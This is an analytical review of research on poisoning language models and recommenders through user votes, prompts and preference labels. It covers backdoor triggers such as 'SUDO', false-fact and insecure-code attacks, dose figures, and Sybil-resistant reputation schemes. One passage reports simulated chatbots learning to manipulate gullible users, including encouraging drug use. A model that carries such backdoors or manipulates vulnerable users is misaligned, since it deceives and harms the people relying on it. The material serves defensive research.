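The false news consisted of four headlines, about Apple, the S&P 500, the Federal Reserve and US unemployment. One reported that the S&P 500 had fallen 9% in a single day. Because training involves chance, Hilel and colleagues repeated it 60 times per headline for each mixture of poisoned and ordinary examples. The resulting 240 runs per mixture make these the most reliable figures in the study. But the success rates overstate the attack's effect, because the model often preferred the false headline before the attack. Hilel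 and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of a small model. With 10,000 ordinary examples in the mixture, the attack raised the success rate by 41 percentage points.

In the code test, the attacker wanted the model to write programs that connect to a sensitive service, such as a cryptocurrency exchange, without checking its security certificate. Someone who intercepts the connection could then read or alter the traffic. In this test, 2,000 of the 5,000 examples (40%) were poisoned, although Hilel and colleagues write that a few hundred are enough to change the model's code.

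None of the attacks noticeably harmed the model's general abilities. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short exam covering many academic subjects, stayed around 60%. A provider that checked only such scores before releasing the model would have found nothing wrong.

The ordinary examples did little to counteract the attacker's. Zephyr's makers had already trained it on UltraFeedback, and Hilel and colleagues chose the data partly because it would barely change the model. The examples were also unrelated to the attacker's claims. In the earlier film example, only honest ratings of Film D protected it. In this test, no honest users downvoted a false statement about the Federal Reserve, so the test does not show what would happen if many did.

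However, honest users might not reliably downvote false answers, since a user who believes an answer has no reason to downvote it. *Who's in Charge?* found that people tended to rate Claude favourably in conversations that had the potential to disempower them. It warns that such ratings could create bad incentives if developers trained on them.

### When the model answers in its own words

A two-option test can detect a change that users would almost never see. Suppose tuning raises the probability of a false sentence from one in a billion to one in a million, while the honest sentence stays at one in two million. The attack now succeeds in the test because the false sentence is more likely than the honest one, but the model would still almost never write either.

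The 2026 version of the study therefore adds open-ended questions, such as what a wag is. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave each answer about facts or news one score between 0 and 1 for repeating the attacker's claim and another for subtler influence, such as a negative slant. The final score was 0.7 times the first plus 0.3 times the second, and an answer counted as poisoned if it scored at least 0.4. An answer that showed only subtler influence could score at most 0.3, so every poisoned answer repeated the claim at least in part. For code, a program checked whether the certificate check was missing.

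Insecure code appeared in 60% of the outputs. Invented facts reached only 16%, even when 5,000 of 10,000 training examples were poisoned. For large amounts of training data, the poster reports 11% for invented facts and 8% for false news. It also reports that false news succeeded in 86.7% of multiple-choice questions.

A plausible explanation for the gap between code and facts is that insecure code requires a smaller change to what the model writes. A model that is already writing a request to a website needs to add only one short setting to make the code insecure. To tell someone about wags, it must produce the whole invented claim unprompted, when it could write many other things about an unfamiliar word. This explanation is a conjecture, since the study tested only one kind of insecure code. If it is right, ordinary users' votes are more dangerous where a small choice matters, such as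 which software package to install or which of two brands to name first.

Two details of the method also affect how far the results can be trusted. For the open-ended tests, Hilel and colleagues used a fifth of the original learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one, to keep the model from collapsing, so the open-ended and multiple-choice figures come from differently tuned models. The appendix also lists a file of invented facts used for both training and evaluation. Hilel and colleagues argue that their questions measure more than memorisation, but some of the multiple-choice success may come from sentences the model had already seen with an upvote.

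The effects were far smaller when Hilel and colleagues replaced KTO with DPO, with success rates of 11% and 5%. They call the results comparable and conclude in the abstract that the vulnerability does not depend on the choice of loss function. The figures support the weaker conclusion that DPO may not be immune. An attacker could supply both halves of a DPO pair by upvoting a false answer and downvoting an honest answer to the same prompt, but the provider would have to choose to pair them.

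### How far a single user could get

Hilel and colleagues describe a threat in which "a single unprivileged user" can cause lasting changes for everyone. One person could do the work involved. At the rate they measured for GPT-5, an attacker would need about 465 prompts to collect 200 false answers, and could downvote the other 265 responses. The attacker needs no access to the model's parameters and no technical skill beyond wording the request.

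In the main experiments, however, this one user supplied at least a tenth of the training data. No single account comes near that share on a service with hundreds of millions of users. The claim applies to such a service only if a few hundred poisoned examples work almost regardless of how much other data the model is trained on. A small company that tunes a model on a few thousand votes from its own customers is much closer to the experimental conditions.

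The study also does not cover how a provider turns users' votes into training examples. Instead, a script assembled the examples from prepared statements and assigned the votes. A real provider might accept only a few votes from each account, delete near-duplicates or discard unusual conversations. A filter for unusual conversations could catch the attacker's requests, because the false claim appears in the user's own message before the model repeats it. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that providers' private filters may already block the attack. They contacted major providers about it but could not test a commercial pipeline.

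Even an accepted vote may not count toward the response the attacker meant to rate. In the Claude data used in *Who's in Charge?*, each rating applies to a whole conversation, so anyone training on the data would have to decide which responses the rating should count toward. An attacker can avoid this problem by ending the conversation after one exchange.

The experiments also did not test how long the changes last. Hilel and colleagues questioned their models after a single round of tuning, but a commercial provider may tune again on new data or switch to a different base model. A false fact could fade in later rounds, or the attacker might have to keep voting to keep it in place.

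Some pipelines would give an attacker more control than Hilel and colleagues assumed. In Jin and colleagues' method, the developer trains on answers rewritten in response to user complaints. A fake complaint could therefore add a false claim to the rewritten answer, and the attacker wouldn't have to get the model to produce that claim by chance. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Poisoning with prompts alone

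An attacker may not need votes at all. In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who contribute only prompts. In their setup, the developer tunes the model on users' prompts and scores its answers only with a reward model. The attackers want the model to give toxic answers whenever a chosen word comes up, such as a politician's name.

The attackers exploit mistakes by the reward model. Some prompts lead to answers that are toxic but still score highly, and if those prompts also contain the name of the politician they are targeting, training links the name with toxicity. The attackers cannot see the developer's reward model, so they search for such prompts with a small public language model and a public classifier of offensive language, hoping that other reward models make similar mistakes. In the simpler version of the attack, they select existing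 sentences to use as prompts, while in a more elaborate version a program adjusts the prompt until the public model reliably repeats a chosen toxic sentence.

Chen and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and on three smaller models, using 4,000 prompts. A classifier rated the toxicity of the answers from 0 to 1. Before tuning, Llama 2 scored 0.079 on prompts without the politician's name and 0.074 on prompts with it. The elaborate version of the attack gave these scores:

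| Share of poisoned prompts | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts without the name | 0.078 | 0.131 | 0.134 | 0.129 | 0.139 |
| Prompts with the name | 0.254 | 0.179 | 0.184 | 0.232 | 0.217 |

The name made the answers more toxic at every dose, but the smallest dose, 40 prompts, had the largest effect. If the attack worked as Chen and colleagues describe, more poison should not have made it weaker. Chance probably accounts for part of the 0.254 at that smallest dose. The simpler version reached 0.138 with 1% of the prompts and 0.204 with half of them.

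The results for the smaller models help explain what the attack does. A model with 2.7 billion parameters was fairly toxic from the start, scoring 0.260 on prompts with the name. Tuning on clean everyday dialogue lowered this to 0.056. The score was 0.130 when random sentences containing the name were mixed into the training prompts, and 0.252 with the elaborate attack. In this test, the attack mostly stopped the safety training from working for one name, rather than making the model worse than before. On a second set of training prompts, the attack raised the score above its starting point, to 0.346. It made little difference to the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters and, after tuning on the dialogue, scored 0.243 with the attack and 0.222 without.

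Chen and colleagues estimate that 2 to 10 people could supply 1% of the prompts. They base this on InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose developers used 4,000 to 20,000 prompts, about 38 from each user. With those numbers, 2 to 6 people would be enough if the developer selected every prompt they submitted. The estimate is out of date for any provider that draws on millions of conversations.

Chen and colleagues concede that a better reward model would weaken their attack and that stronger language models might refuse many of the prompts. They suggest checking high-scoring answers with several reward models and discarding any that one of them rates as harmful. This would do little against the votes in *LLM Hypnosis*, because a false headline about the S&P 500 is not toxic and the attacker's vote is itself the judgement the model learns from.

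Their attack does have more possible targets, since it works on developers who train on users' prompts but ignore their votes. Neither study covers a pipeline like the one Han and colleagues described at Meta, in which users' heart reactions train one of three reward models. False votes there would first have to change that model's scores and then outweigh the other two models.

### Follow-up work in 2026

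No independent team appears to have repeated the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments. The closest work from 2026 concerns attackers who flip labels in an existing set of preference pairs, so that DPO treats the worse response as the better one. If $z=\beta s(y_w)-\beta s(y_l)$ is the model's margin in favour of the preferred response, the gradient of the DPO loss is $-(1-\sigma(z))\nabla z$ with the correct label and $\sigma(z)\nabla z$ with the flipped one. Flipping the label therefore changes the gradient by exactly $\nabla z$, however confident the model was.

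In a simple enough model, $\nabla z$ stays the same throughout training. Each possible label flip then corresponds to a fixed vector, and the attacker looks for a small set of vectors that add up to the desired change. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* tests two algorithms for this search on artificial data and on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. One algorithm's success depended sharply on the setting of a penalty term, and the other worked much better when the vectors overlapped less. Unlike an ordinary user, these attackers can inspect the dataset and choose whose labels to flip, but they cannot write new prompts as a user can.

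*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) tries to make DPO withstand flipped labels. Such a defence might also help against an ordinary user's false votes, since an upvote for a false answer is in effect a wrong label. But it would have to handle wrong labels that all concern one topic, where there may be no correct labels to counter them.

Developers increasingly train models on tasks where a program, instead of a user's vote, determines whether the result is correct, for example by testing code. False votes cannot affect this training. However, it would not necessarily undo an attack that entered through votes at another stage, because code that skips a certificate check can still pass its tests.

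## Whether the share or the number of poisoned examples decides the outcome

The danger an attack like the one in *LLM Hypnosis* would pose to a large service depends on whether it requires a certain poisoned share (the attacker's examples as a fraction of all training examples) or a certain poisoned count (their absolute number). If it requires a certain share, the attacker needs more poisoned examples as honest votes accumulate, so dilution protects large services. Additional honest votes don't help if the attack requires only a certain count.

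Suppose a provider trains on one million feedback items and accepts at most ten from each account. An attack that must poison 1% of the data needs 10,000 items, or 1,000 accounts, while one that needs only 250 items takes 25 accounts. If the service grows to 100 million items, the first attack needs 100,000 accounts and the second still needs 25. The 250 figure comes from an experiment on a different stage of training, and nobody has shown that 250 feedback items would be enough.

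### Experiments on preference data

The early experiments reported the share of examples that were poisoned. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, imagined a dishonest paid annotator who writes harmful requests ending in a secret word, "SUDO". For each request, the annotator sees two answers from a model without safety training and marks the more harmful one as better. If the attack works, the model gives a harmful answer to anyone who adds "SUDO" to a request and behaves normally otherwise. Researchers call such a hidden behaviour a backdoor and the secret word its trigger. Like an ordinary user, this annotator cannot write the answers, but ordinary users would rarely get to choose between answers from a model without safety training.

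Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on 42,537 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset by adding the trigger to some prompts and swapping their preferred and rejected answers. Before the attack, a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs with the trigger. Poisoning only 212 comparisons (0.5%) lowered this to 43% and left accuracy on pairs without the trigger unchanged.

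The language model was harder to corrupt because it writes its own answers during reinforcement learning, so the attacker cannot choose them. The attacker had to poison 5% of the comparisons, about 2,100, for the backdoor to appear, but 3% was enough if all the poisoned prompts concerned a single topic, murder, or if reinforcement learning made two passes through the data.

Two training passes with 3% of the data poisoned exposed the model to more poisoned prompts than one pass with 5% poisoned, yet produced a weaker backdoor. Rando and Tramèr took this as a sign that the share of poisoned examples matters more than the number. But repeating an example is not the same as adding a different one. The dataset also stayed the same size throughout, so the share and the number of distinct poisoned examples always rose together.

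An attacker who chooses examples well needs fewer of them. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, attacked DPO using the same 42,537 comparisons. They first trained a model on the clean data, then flipped the comparisons in which that model favoured the preferred answer most strongly. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers from the resulting Llama 2 model from 1 to 5. With a trigger, flipping 212 comparisons chosen this way (0.5% of the data) gave a rating of 3.42, while flipping about 1,700 at random (4%) gave 3.43.

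An outsider could not easily use this method because it requires the developer's data and a model trained on that data. Using a public model to choose the comparisons might not work either, because the most influential comparisons for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for two other models.

Without a trigger, the attack needed far more poisoned data. In a test on Mistral 7B, flipping a selected 25% of the comparisons had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. Flipping half at random leaves no information about which answers people preferred, so the attacker had to cancel out the honest data almost completely.

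Other attacks changed the model's behaviour for everyone with much smaller shares. In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a privileged attacker wanted a model to praise or criticise one of six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, in answers to ordinary questions. A language model wrote the poisoned answers. After training on the poisoned data, the target model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and a poisoned reward model picked the best one for further training. An attack counted as successful if the desired mentions became more common and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. After three rounds, the attack succeeded in 18 of 24 tests. In 10 of the 12 tests with a positive message, the mentions appeared in at least 95% of those answers.

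Poisoned feedback can also make a model's answers longer. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) chose this goal because AI companies often charge by length. They took comparisons in which people had rejected the longer answer, excluded those whose reversal would most disturb the safety training, and flipped the preference in the remaining ones with the largest difference in length. Flipping 5% of the data raised the average answer from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words). The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one to 73% of prompts, compared with 57% when the flips were random.

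The table gives both measures for these attacks.

| Study and goal | Clean comparisons | Poisoned count | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, harmful answers after a trigger | 42,537 | about 2,100 | 5% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, harmful answers after a trigger | 42,537 | 212, selected | 0.5% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, harmful answers without a trigger | 42,537 | about 10,600, selected | 25% |
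| Baumgärtner and colleagues, mentions of a target, Reddit data | 349,000 | 3,500 | 1% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, mentions of a target, Anthropic data | 44,000 | 2,000 | 4.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, longer answers | about 330,000 | about 16,500 | 5% |

The two datasets in *Best-of-Venom* come closest to separating the effect of the share of poisoned examples from the effect of their number. The Reddit dataset was eight times as large as the other and its poisoned share was less than a quarter as high, yet the attack worked for most targets on both. But the datasets also differed in content. The 1% figure also understates the model's exposure to poisoned data, because the developer in this setup first trains the language model on the preferred answers alone, about 5% of which the attacker wrote.

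### How the effect grows with the dose

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 models tuned with DPO. In one test, the attacker added the trigger phrase "What do you think?" to 3% of the prompts and inserted a name, such as Tesla or Starbucks, into the preferred answers. Averaged over four names, the increase in mentions after the trigger ranged from less than one percentage point for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the effect grew from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, but in the Yi-1.5 family the larger model was more resistant.

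Fu and colleagues also varied the dose from 0.01% to 5%. For Llama-3-8b and the name Tesla, they fitted the formula

$$\log f = 143.37\,r-7.41$$

where $f$ is the frequency of mentions and $r$ the poisoned share. The formula gives these frequencies:

| Poisoned share | 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention Tesla | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.25% | 4.5% | 79% |

Under Fu and colleagues' formula for this attack, a poisoned share of 0.1% has almost no effect, and most of the change comes between 3% and 5%. This is evidence against their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. They too used a dataset of fixed size, so the formula would fit equally well with the number of poisoned examples in place of the share.

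### A near-constant number of documents

To separate the effect of the share from that of the number, an experimenter has to hold the number of poisoned examples fixed and add clean data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They studied pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text before any preference tuning. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

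Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest in its standard run. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack also worked about equally well when they halved or doubled the amount of text for the two smaller models. This suggests that it didn't succeed on larger models only because they learn more from each example, which could offset the additional clean text.

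They found a similar pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. In another, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German after a trigger. The attack passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to the GPT-3.5 results is

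$$s=\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

where $s$ is the success rate, $n$ the size of the dataset and $k$ the poisoned count. Solving for $k$ gives

$$k=\frac{\log\log(n/2)-\log\log(1/s)}{\log(1/0.9)}$$

A double logarithm grows slowly. Increasing the dataset a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about 17%. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

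The result from Souly and colleagues is the best evidence that an attack can depend on the count alone, but it comes from an easier kind of attack than false voting. The attacker writes complete training examples that show the model exactly what to do after the trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test preference tuning, where the attacker may have to wait for the model to produce an answer that helps the attack. The number of examples needed also varied with the learning rate. With GPT-3.5, 20 poisoned examples were enough for 80% success at the highest rate they tried, compared with 90 at the lowest.

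The clean data in these tests also did not contradict the backdoor. In the Llama test, Souly and colleagues added more harmless questions with ordinary answers, but no clean example contained the trigger followed by a refusal. The experiment therefore measured dilution by unrelated data, which had little effect.

Data that contradicted the poisoned examples had a much larger effect. When Souly and colleagues further trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 models on examples of German questions answered in English, about 100 examples reduced the attack's success to below 30%. Training on these examples after the poisoned ones, instead of mixing the two, may have helped. In the Llama test, for instance, a long stretch of ordinary clean training after the poison also removed the backdoor almost completely.

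### The theory of how many examples are needed

Mathematical work on preference poisoning helps explain when honest data hinders an attacker. It mostly concerns log-linear models, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines how likely each response is. Training such a model with DPO ends at the weights where the gradients from all the examples sum to zero.

Let $\theta^\dagger$ be the weights that the attacker wants and $\theta_\mu$ the weights before tuning. The attacker has to overcome the pull of the honest data at $\theta^\dagger$, which is

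$$g^\dagger=\sum_i g_i(\theta^\dagger)+\lambda(\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on honest comparison $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting weights. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves that flipping one label shifts the total by at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is the DPO setting from the first section. An attacker therefore needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/2\beta$ flips to reach the target exactly.

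This bound includes the combined pull of the honest comparisons against the attacker, but not their total number. Comparisons on unrelated subjects add nothing to that pull if they share no features with the attacker's goal, because they pull no harder when the model has the attacker's weights than when it has the weights that honest training would have reached, where all the pulls cancel.

Suppose instead that $m$ honest comparisons oppose the goal, and each has half the maximum influence of one flip. Ignoring the penalty term, the attacker then needs at least $m/2$ flips. If 200 comparisons in a million oppose the goal, the minimum is 100 flips. If all one million oppose it, the minimum is 500,000. The same formula can therefore require a fixed number of flips for one goal and a fixed share of the data for another.

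Flipping labels can also fail no matter how many labels the attacker controls. There may be no combination of flips that changes the model as the attacker wants, for example because none of the available comparisons concerns the attacker's topic. Finding out whether such a combination exists is computationally hard in general. A user who writes new prompts is less restricted, because those prompts can introduce the topic.

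Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied attackers who add new comparisons instead of flipping old ones. For both DPO and training with a reward model, they derived upper bounds on the number of added comparisons needed, and these bounds grow in proportion to the size of the honest dataset. An upper bound shows only that a certain number is enough, so fewer may also work. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* therefore overstates the result when it describes it as showing that the attacker must add poison in proportion to the honest data.

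A lower bound could prove that large datasets are safe, and Nika and colleagues have one for DPO:

$$\hat n\ \ge\ 2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\left(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu\rVert-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\right)^2\right\rceil-\bar n$$

where $\hat n$ is the poisoned count, $\bar n$ the number of honest comparisons, $\epsilon'$ a tolerance for missing the target, and $\xi$ a constant of about 0.28. The honest comparisons enter with a minus sign because they might happen to favour the attacker's goal. With enough honest data the bound drops below zero and no longer rules anything out. The theory thus leaves open whether an attack on a large dataset needs a large count.

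*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines a related setting, in which a system keeps learning from rewards while an attacker alters them. It proves that some attacks in this setting require a lot of tampering. In an attack that requires less, the attacker leaves the reward for the desired action alone and lowers the rewards for the alternatives. Once the system has learned to prefer the desired action, it seldom tries anything else, so the attacker rarely has to intervene and the total amount of tampering grows more slowly than the length of training.

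This works only if some set of altered rewards can make the attacker's chosen action strictly better than every alternative without changing that action's own reward. The way the system represents its options can make that impossible. For example, a restaurant recommender might describe a medium-spicy curry as halfway between a mild one and a hot one, and predict ratings from a weighted sum of these features. The medium curry's predicted rating is then always the average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both. For targets like this, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the amount of poisoning needed must grow in proportion to the length of training, even if the system has no special defences.

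The attacker in these proofs can change every reward after seeing what the system did, including rewards from honest users. A fake user can only add false feedback alongside the honest feedback, so we can't directly convert the result into a number of fake accounts. The proofs also don't cover language models, whose features change during training.

### Narrow goals and common behaviours

The experiments with language models broadly fit the idea that the amount of poison an attacker needs depends on how much honest data contradicts it. Fu and colleagues kept the share of poisoned examples at 3% and tried different triggers for making models mention Tesla. Llama-3-8b's mentions rose by 97 percentage points with "SUDO" and 94 with "energy saving mode", but by only 7 with "please" and 6 with "What do you think?" People often write "please" to a chatbot, so the honest data includes many normal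 answers to prompts containing it. Honest users hardly ever write "SUDO", so almost no honest examples counteract the poisoned ones. This explanation doesn't cover every result, since a smiley also made a poor trigger.

Models can also learn to treat one group of people differently without any secret word. In one set of experiments, researchers used KTO to train chatbots on ratings from simulated users, some of whom sounded gullible and rewarded harmful answers. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to manipulate them while behaving normally with almost everyone else. A chatbot playing a therapist, for example, learned to encourage drug use. The gullible users fared about as badly when they were 2% of the population as when they were a much larger share.

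The other 98% of users did not protect the remaining 2%, because the model could tell the two groups apart from what they wrote. Adding public data that rewards harmless answers helped little, even when it made up most of the training set. An attacker could exploit the same effect by imitating the people they want to influence, though nobody in these simulations was attacking the system. The researchers suggested that the absolute number of exploitable examples probably matters more than their share, but they did not establish a minimum number.

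A narrow goal may therefore need only a certain number of poisoned examples, provided that honest users say little about the topic. In the closest test that used votes, the false financial headlines in *LLM Hypnosis*, a fivefold increase in unrelated honest examples weakened the attack only moderately. A service with one million feedback items might have 200 about a little-known software library. An attacker who cast 250 votes about that library from 25 accounts would supply 0.025% of all feedback but most of the feedback about the library. Obscure products on a recommender system are vulnerable in the same way.

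Changing a common behaviour is more likely to require poisoning a certain share of all the feedback. Users judge the safety, length and tone of answers in conversations on every subject, so honest votes on these qualities increase as the service grows. This would explain why Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip a quarter of the labels in a safety dataset to make a model more harmful without a trigger.

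*Best-of-Venom* reports an apparent exception, in which a small share of poisoned examples led the model to praise Coca-Cola in nearly all answers. The honest comparisons in that experiment had been collected in advance and contained little or nothing to discourage irrelevant mentions of a soft drink. On a live service, users would see these mentions and could vote against them before the next round of training.

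No published experiment appears to have held the number of false votes fixed while adding honest votes on the same subject. Such a test would show how many honest votes it takes to cancel a false one. A provider would need that number to judge whether its less popular topics are safe from poisoning.

An attacker could try to avoid votes from honest users against the attack by tying a common behaviour to a rare trigger. This suits someone who wants harmful answers for their own use, because they can type the trigger themselves. To mislead other people, the attacker needs a trigger that those people will type without being told to, such as a product name. The attack becomes more useful as more people ask about the product, but honest users are also likely to cast more votes against it.

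## How far the influence of fake accounts can be limited in principle

If a topic attracts only a few hundred honest votes, a provider cannot count on honest users to outvote an attacker. It could instead limit how much each account influences the model, but an attacker can get around a fixed limit by opening more accounts. Recommender researchers therefore looked for rules that keep the total damage small whatever the attacker does with the fake accounts, and proved how well such rules can work.

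### Accounts that earn their influence

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a rule called the influence limiter, which they first published in 2007. It makes each account earn the right to affect other people's recommendations. For the predictions shown to one user, such as Ana from the film example, it works as follows:

1. Every account starts with a small reputation of $c/n$. The operator chooses $n$, the number of fake accounts it wants to withstand, and $c$, the total damage it will accept from them.
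2. When an account rates a film, the limiter shrinks the effect on Ana's prediction so that the extra error cannot exceed the account's reputation.
3. When Ana later rates the film herself, the limiter compares the error of her prediction before and after the account's rating. The account gains reputation if it reduced the error and loses reputation if it increased it.

A simple version shows why this works. Let $q$ be the predicted probability that Ana will like a film, $p$ the prediction if the site took the new rating at face value, and $R$ the account's reputation. The site moves only part of the way towards $p$:

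$$q_{\text{new}}=q+\min(1,R)\,(p-q)$$

The error is the square of the difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if Ana likes the film and 0 if she doesn't. The error always lies between 0 and 1 and is a convex function of the prediction, so moving the prediction a fraction $R$ of the way towards $p$ adds at most $R$ to the error. An account can therefore never lose more reputation than it has. Over its lifetime, it can do at most $c/n$ more harm than good, so $n$ fake accounts can do at most $c$ of net damage.

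Suppose the operator sets $n=1{,}000$ and $c=1$, which gives each account a starting reputation of 0.001, and the site predicts a 20% chance that Ana will like Film D. One fake account that insists she will love it raises the prediction to 20.08%. If 1,000 fake accounts do this one after another, the prediction rises to about 71%. When Ana dislikes the film, the accounts lose nearly half their combined reputation. Repeating the attack would raise the prediction for a second film to only about 53%, and for a third to about 40%. With $c=0.1$, the accounts could raise the prediction for the first film to only 28%.

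The limit applies only to a single user or to a group that receives the same recommendations. If the site keeps a separate set of reputations for each of a million users, the fake accounts can mislead every one of them about a film or two. Resnick and Sami leave open how to combine the evidence from many users safely.

The limiter also caps only the net damage across all items, so an account can build up reputation with good ratings and then use it to promote a single product. The attacker would have to improve Ana's recommendations about as much as it later worsened them, but a seller with only one product might accept that.

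### What honest newcomers lose

An honest newcomer starts with the same tiny reputation as a fake account, so the site largely ignores their first ratings. In the simple version above, suppose a newcomer is always right about films that the site had put at 50%. Each rating then increases their reputation by about half while it is small. If the operator has set $c=1$ and wants to withstand 1,000 fake accounts, the newcomer gets full influence after 19 ratings. If the operator wants to withstand a million, the newcomer needs 36.

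Resnick and Sami prove that this slow growth holds in general. The limiter discards an amount of information at most proportional to $\log(n/c)$ from each honest rater. In 2008 they also proved that, in the worst case, any recommender that keeps the damage from $n$ fake accounts below $c$ must discard information of the order of $\log(n/c)$ from every honest rater.

The proof uses fake accounts that guess at random whether Ana will like each film. Among 1,000 such accounts, about one will be right ten times in a row by luck. Among a million, about one will be right 20 times in a row. The more fake accounts there might be, the longer any account's record of success must be before the site can rely on it. A recommender that had to withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would have to ignore honest raters altogether.

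### Trust that grows only when it is needed

Yu, Shi and colleagues point out in *DSybil* that fake accounts can exploit rules that give early voters the most credit. The accounts can rush to be first to vote for a news story that is sure to become popular, and collect credit for a recommendation that honest voters would soon have produced anyway. Their system, DSybil, is for sites such as Digg, where readers voted for news stories, and for file-sharing networks, where users vote on whether a file is genuine.

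DSybil keeps a separate record of trust for each reader, and every voter starts with none. If the combined trust of a story's voters passes a threshold, DSybil may recommend the story. If no story passes, DSybil picks one at random. When the reader likes a randomly picked story, DSybil gives some initial trust to its new voters and then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it. When the reader dislikes a story, DSybil halves its voters' trust. When the reader likes a story that had already passed the threshold, its voters gain no trust, because the reader was already getting enough help.

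Let $M$ be the largest number of fake accounts that vote on any one story, and $W$ the largest number of honest ones. The expected number of bad stories that the reader ever sees is then at most

$$\frac{1+2p}{pf}\,D\,\big\lceil\log_2 4(W+M)\big\rceil$$

where $p$ is the share of stories that are good and $D$ is the number of like-minded honest users whose votes together cover a fraction $f$ of the good stories. If half the stories are good and five users cover 60% of the good ones, a million fake voters per story can cause at most about 730 bad recommendations. Ten billion can cause about 1,200. Someone who reads 20 stories a day sees 7,300 in a year. Yu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this $D\log M$ growth by more than a constant factor.

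In a year of Digg data, $D$ was below five for 60% coverage, even for a reader whose taste only 1% of users shared. The DSybil paper calculates that with ten billion fake voters per story, about 12% of recommendations would be bad, or 4% if the reader had used DSybil for a month before the attack began.

These results depend on a few very active honest voters. If every Digg user had voted equally often, covering 60% of the stories would have taken at least 240 like-minded users, and the bound would be about 50 times higher. Adding more honest users helps much less than having each one vote more often.

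*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) covers communities in which a user rarely gets advice from the same source twice. A central planner keeps a table of the probability that each pair should interact, where a pair may be two users or a user and an item such as a restaurant. The planner initially allows every interaction. After each one, it observes the payoff and adjusts the whole table, so users can benefit from the experience of people they are connected to only through a long chain of contacts.

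Christiano compares the honest group's total payoff with what its members would have earned by dealing only with one another from the start. With $N$ participants, $T$ interactions and payoffs of at most $\rho$ in size, the shortfall is at most of the order of $\rho\,(NT^2)^{1/3}$. If each participant has $k=T/N$ interactions on average, each dishonest participant adds about $\rho k^{2/3}$ to the total shortfall. When $k$ grows eightfold, this amount grows only fourfold, so the shortfall per interaction falls over time. A shortfall of at least the order of $\rho k^{1/2}$ per dishonest participant is unavoidable.

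This protocol tolerates very noisy payoffs and makes no assumption about how many participants are honest. In exchange, the damage grows in proportion to the number of fake accounts, whereas in DSybil it grows with the logarithm of that number. The protocol also only filters proposals, so a user can use it to decide whether to try a particular restaurant, but not to find the best one.

### Algorithms that limit the damage without reputations

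Some recommenders resist fake profiles better than others even if they treat all accounts alike. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, compared nearest-neighbour methods, which work like the film example in the first section, with what they call linear methods. A linear method learns a probability distribution over complete sets of ratings. If fake users supply a fraction $r$ of the profiles, the distribution is a weighted average:

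$$P_{\text{mixed}}=(1-r)\,P_{\text{honest}}+r\,P_{\text{fake}}$$

For any set of ratings $x$, $P_{\text{mixed}}(x)$ is at least $(1-r)P_{\text{honest}}(x)$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is therefore at most $\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$ for all of a user's ratings together. Spread over the $n$ products that the user has rated, this gives

$$\text{average distortion}\ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

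As Ana rates more films, her ratings fit the honest part of the mixture better, and the method gives the fake part less weight. Suppose a system predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time without an attack. With 10% fake profiles, it can stay above 75% by asking each new user for 21 ratings before recommending anything. If half the profiles are fake, the same formula requires about 139 ratings.

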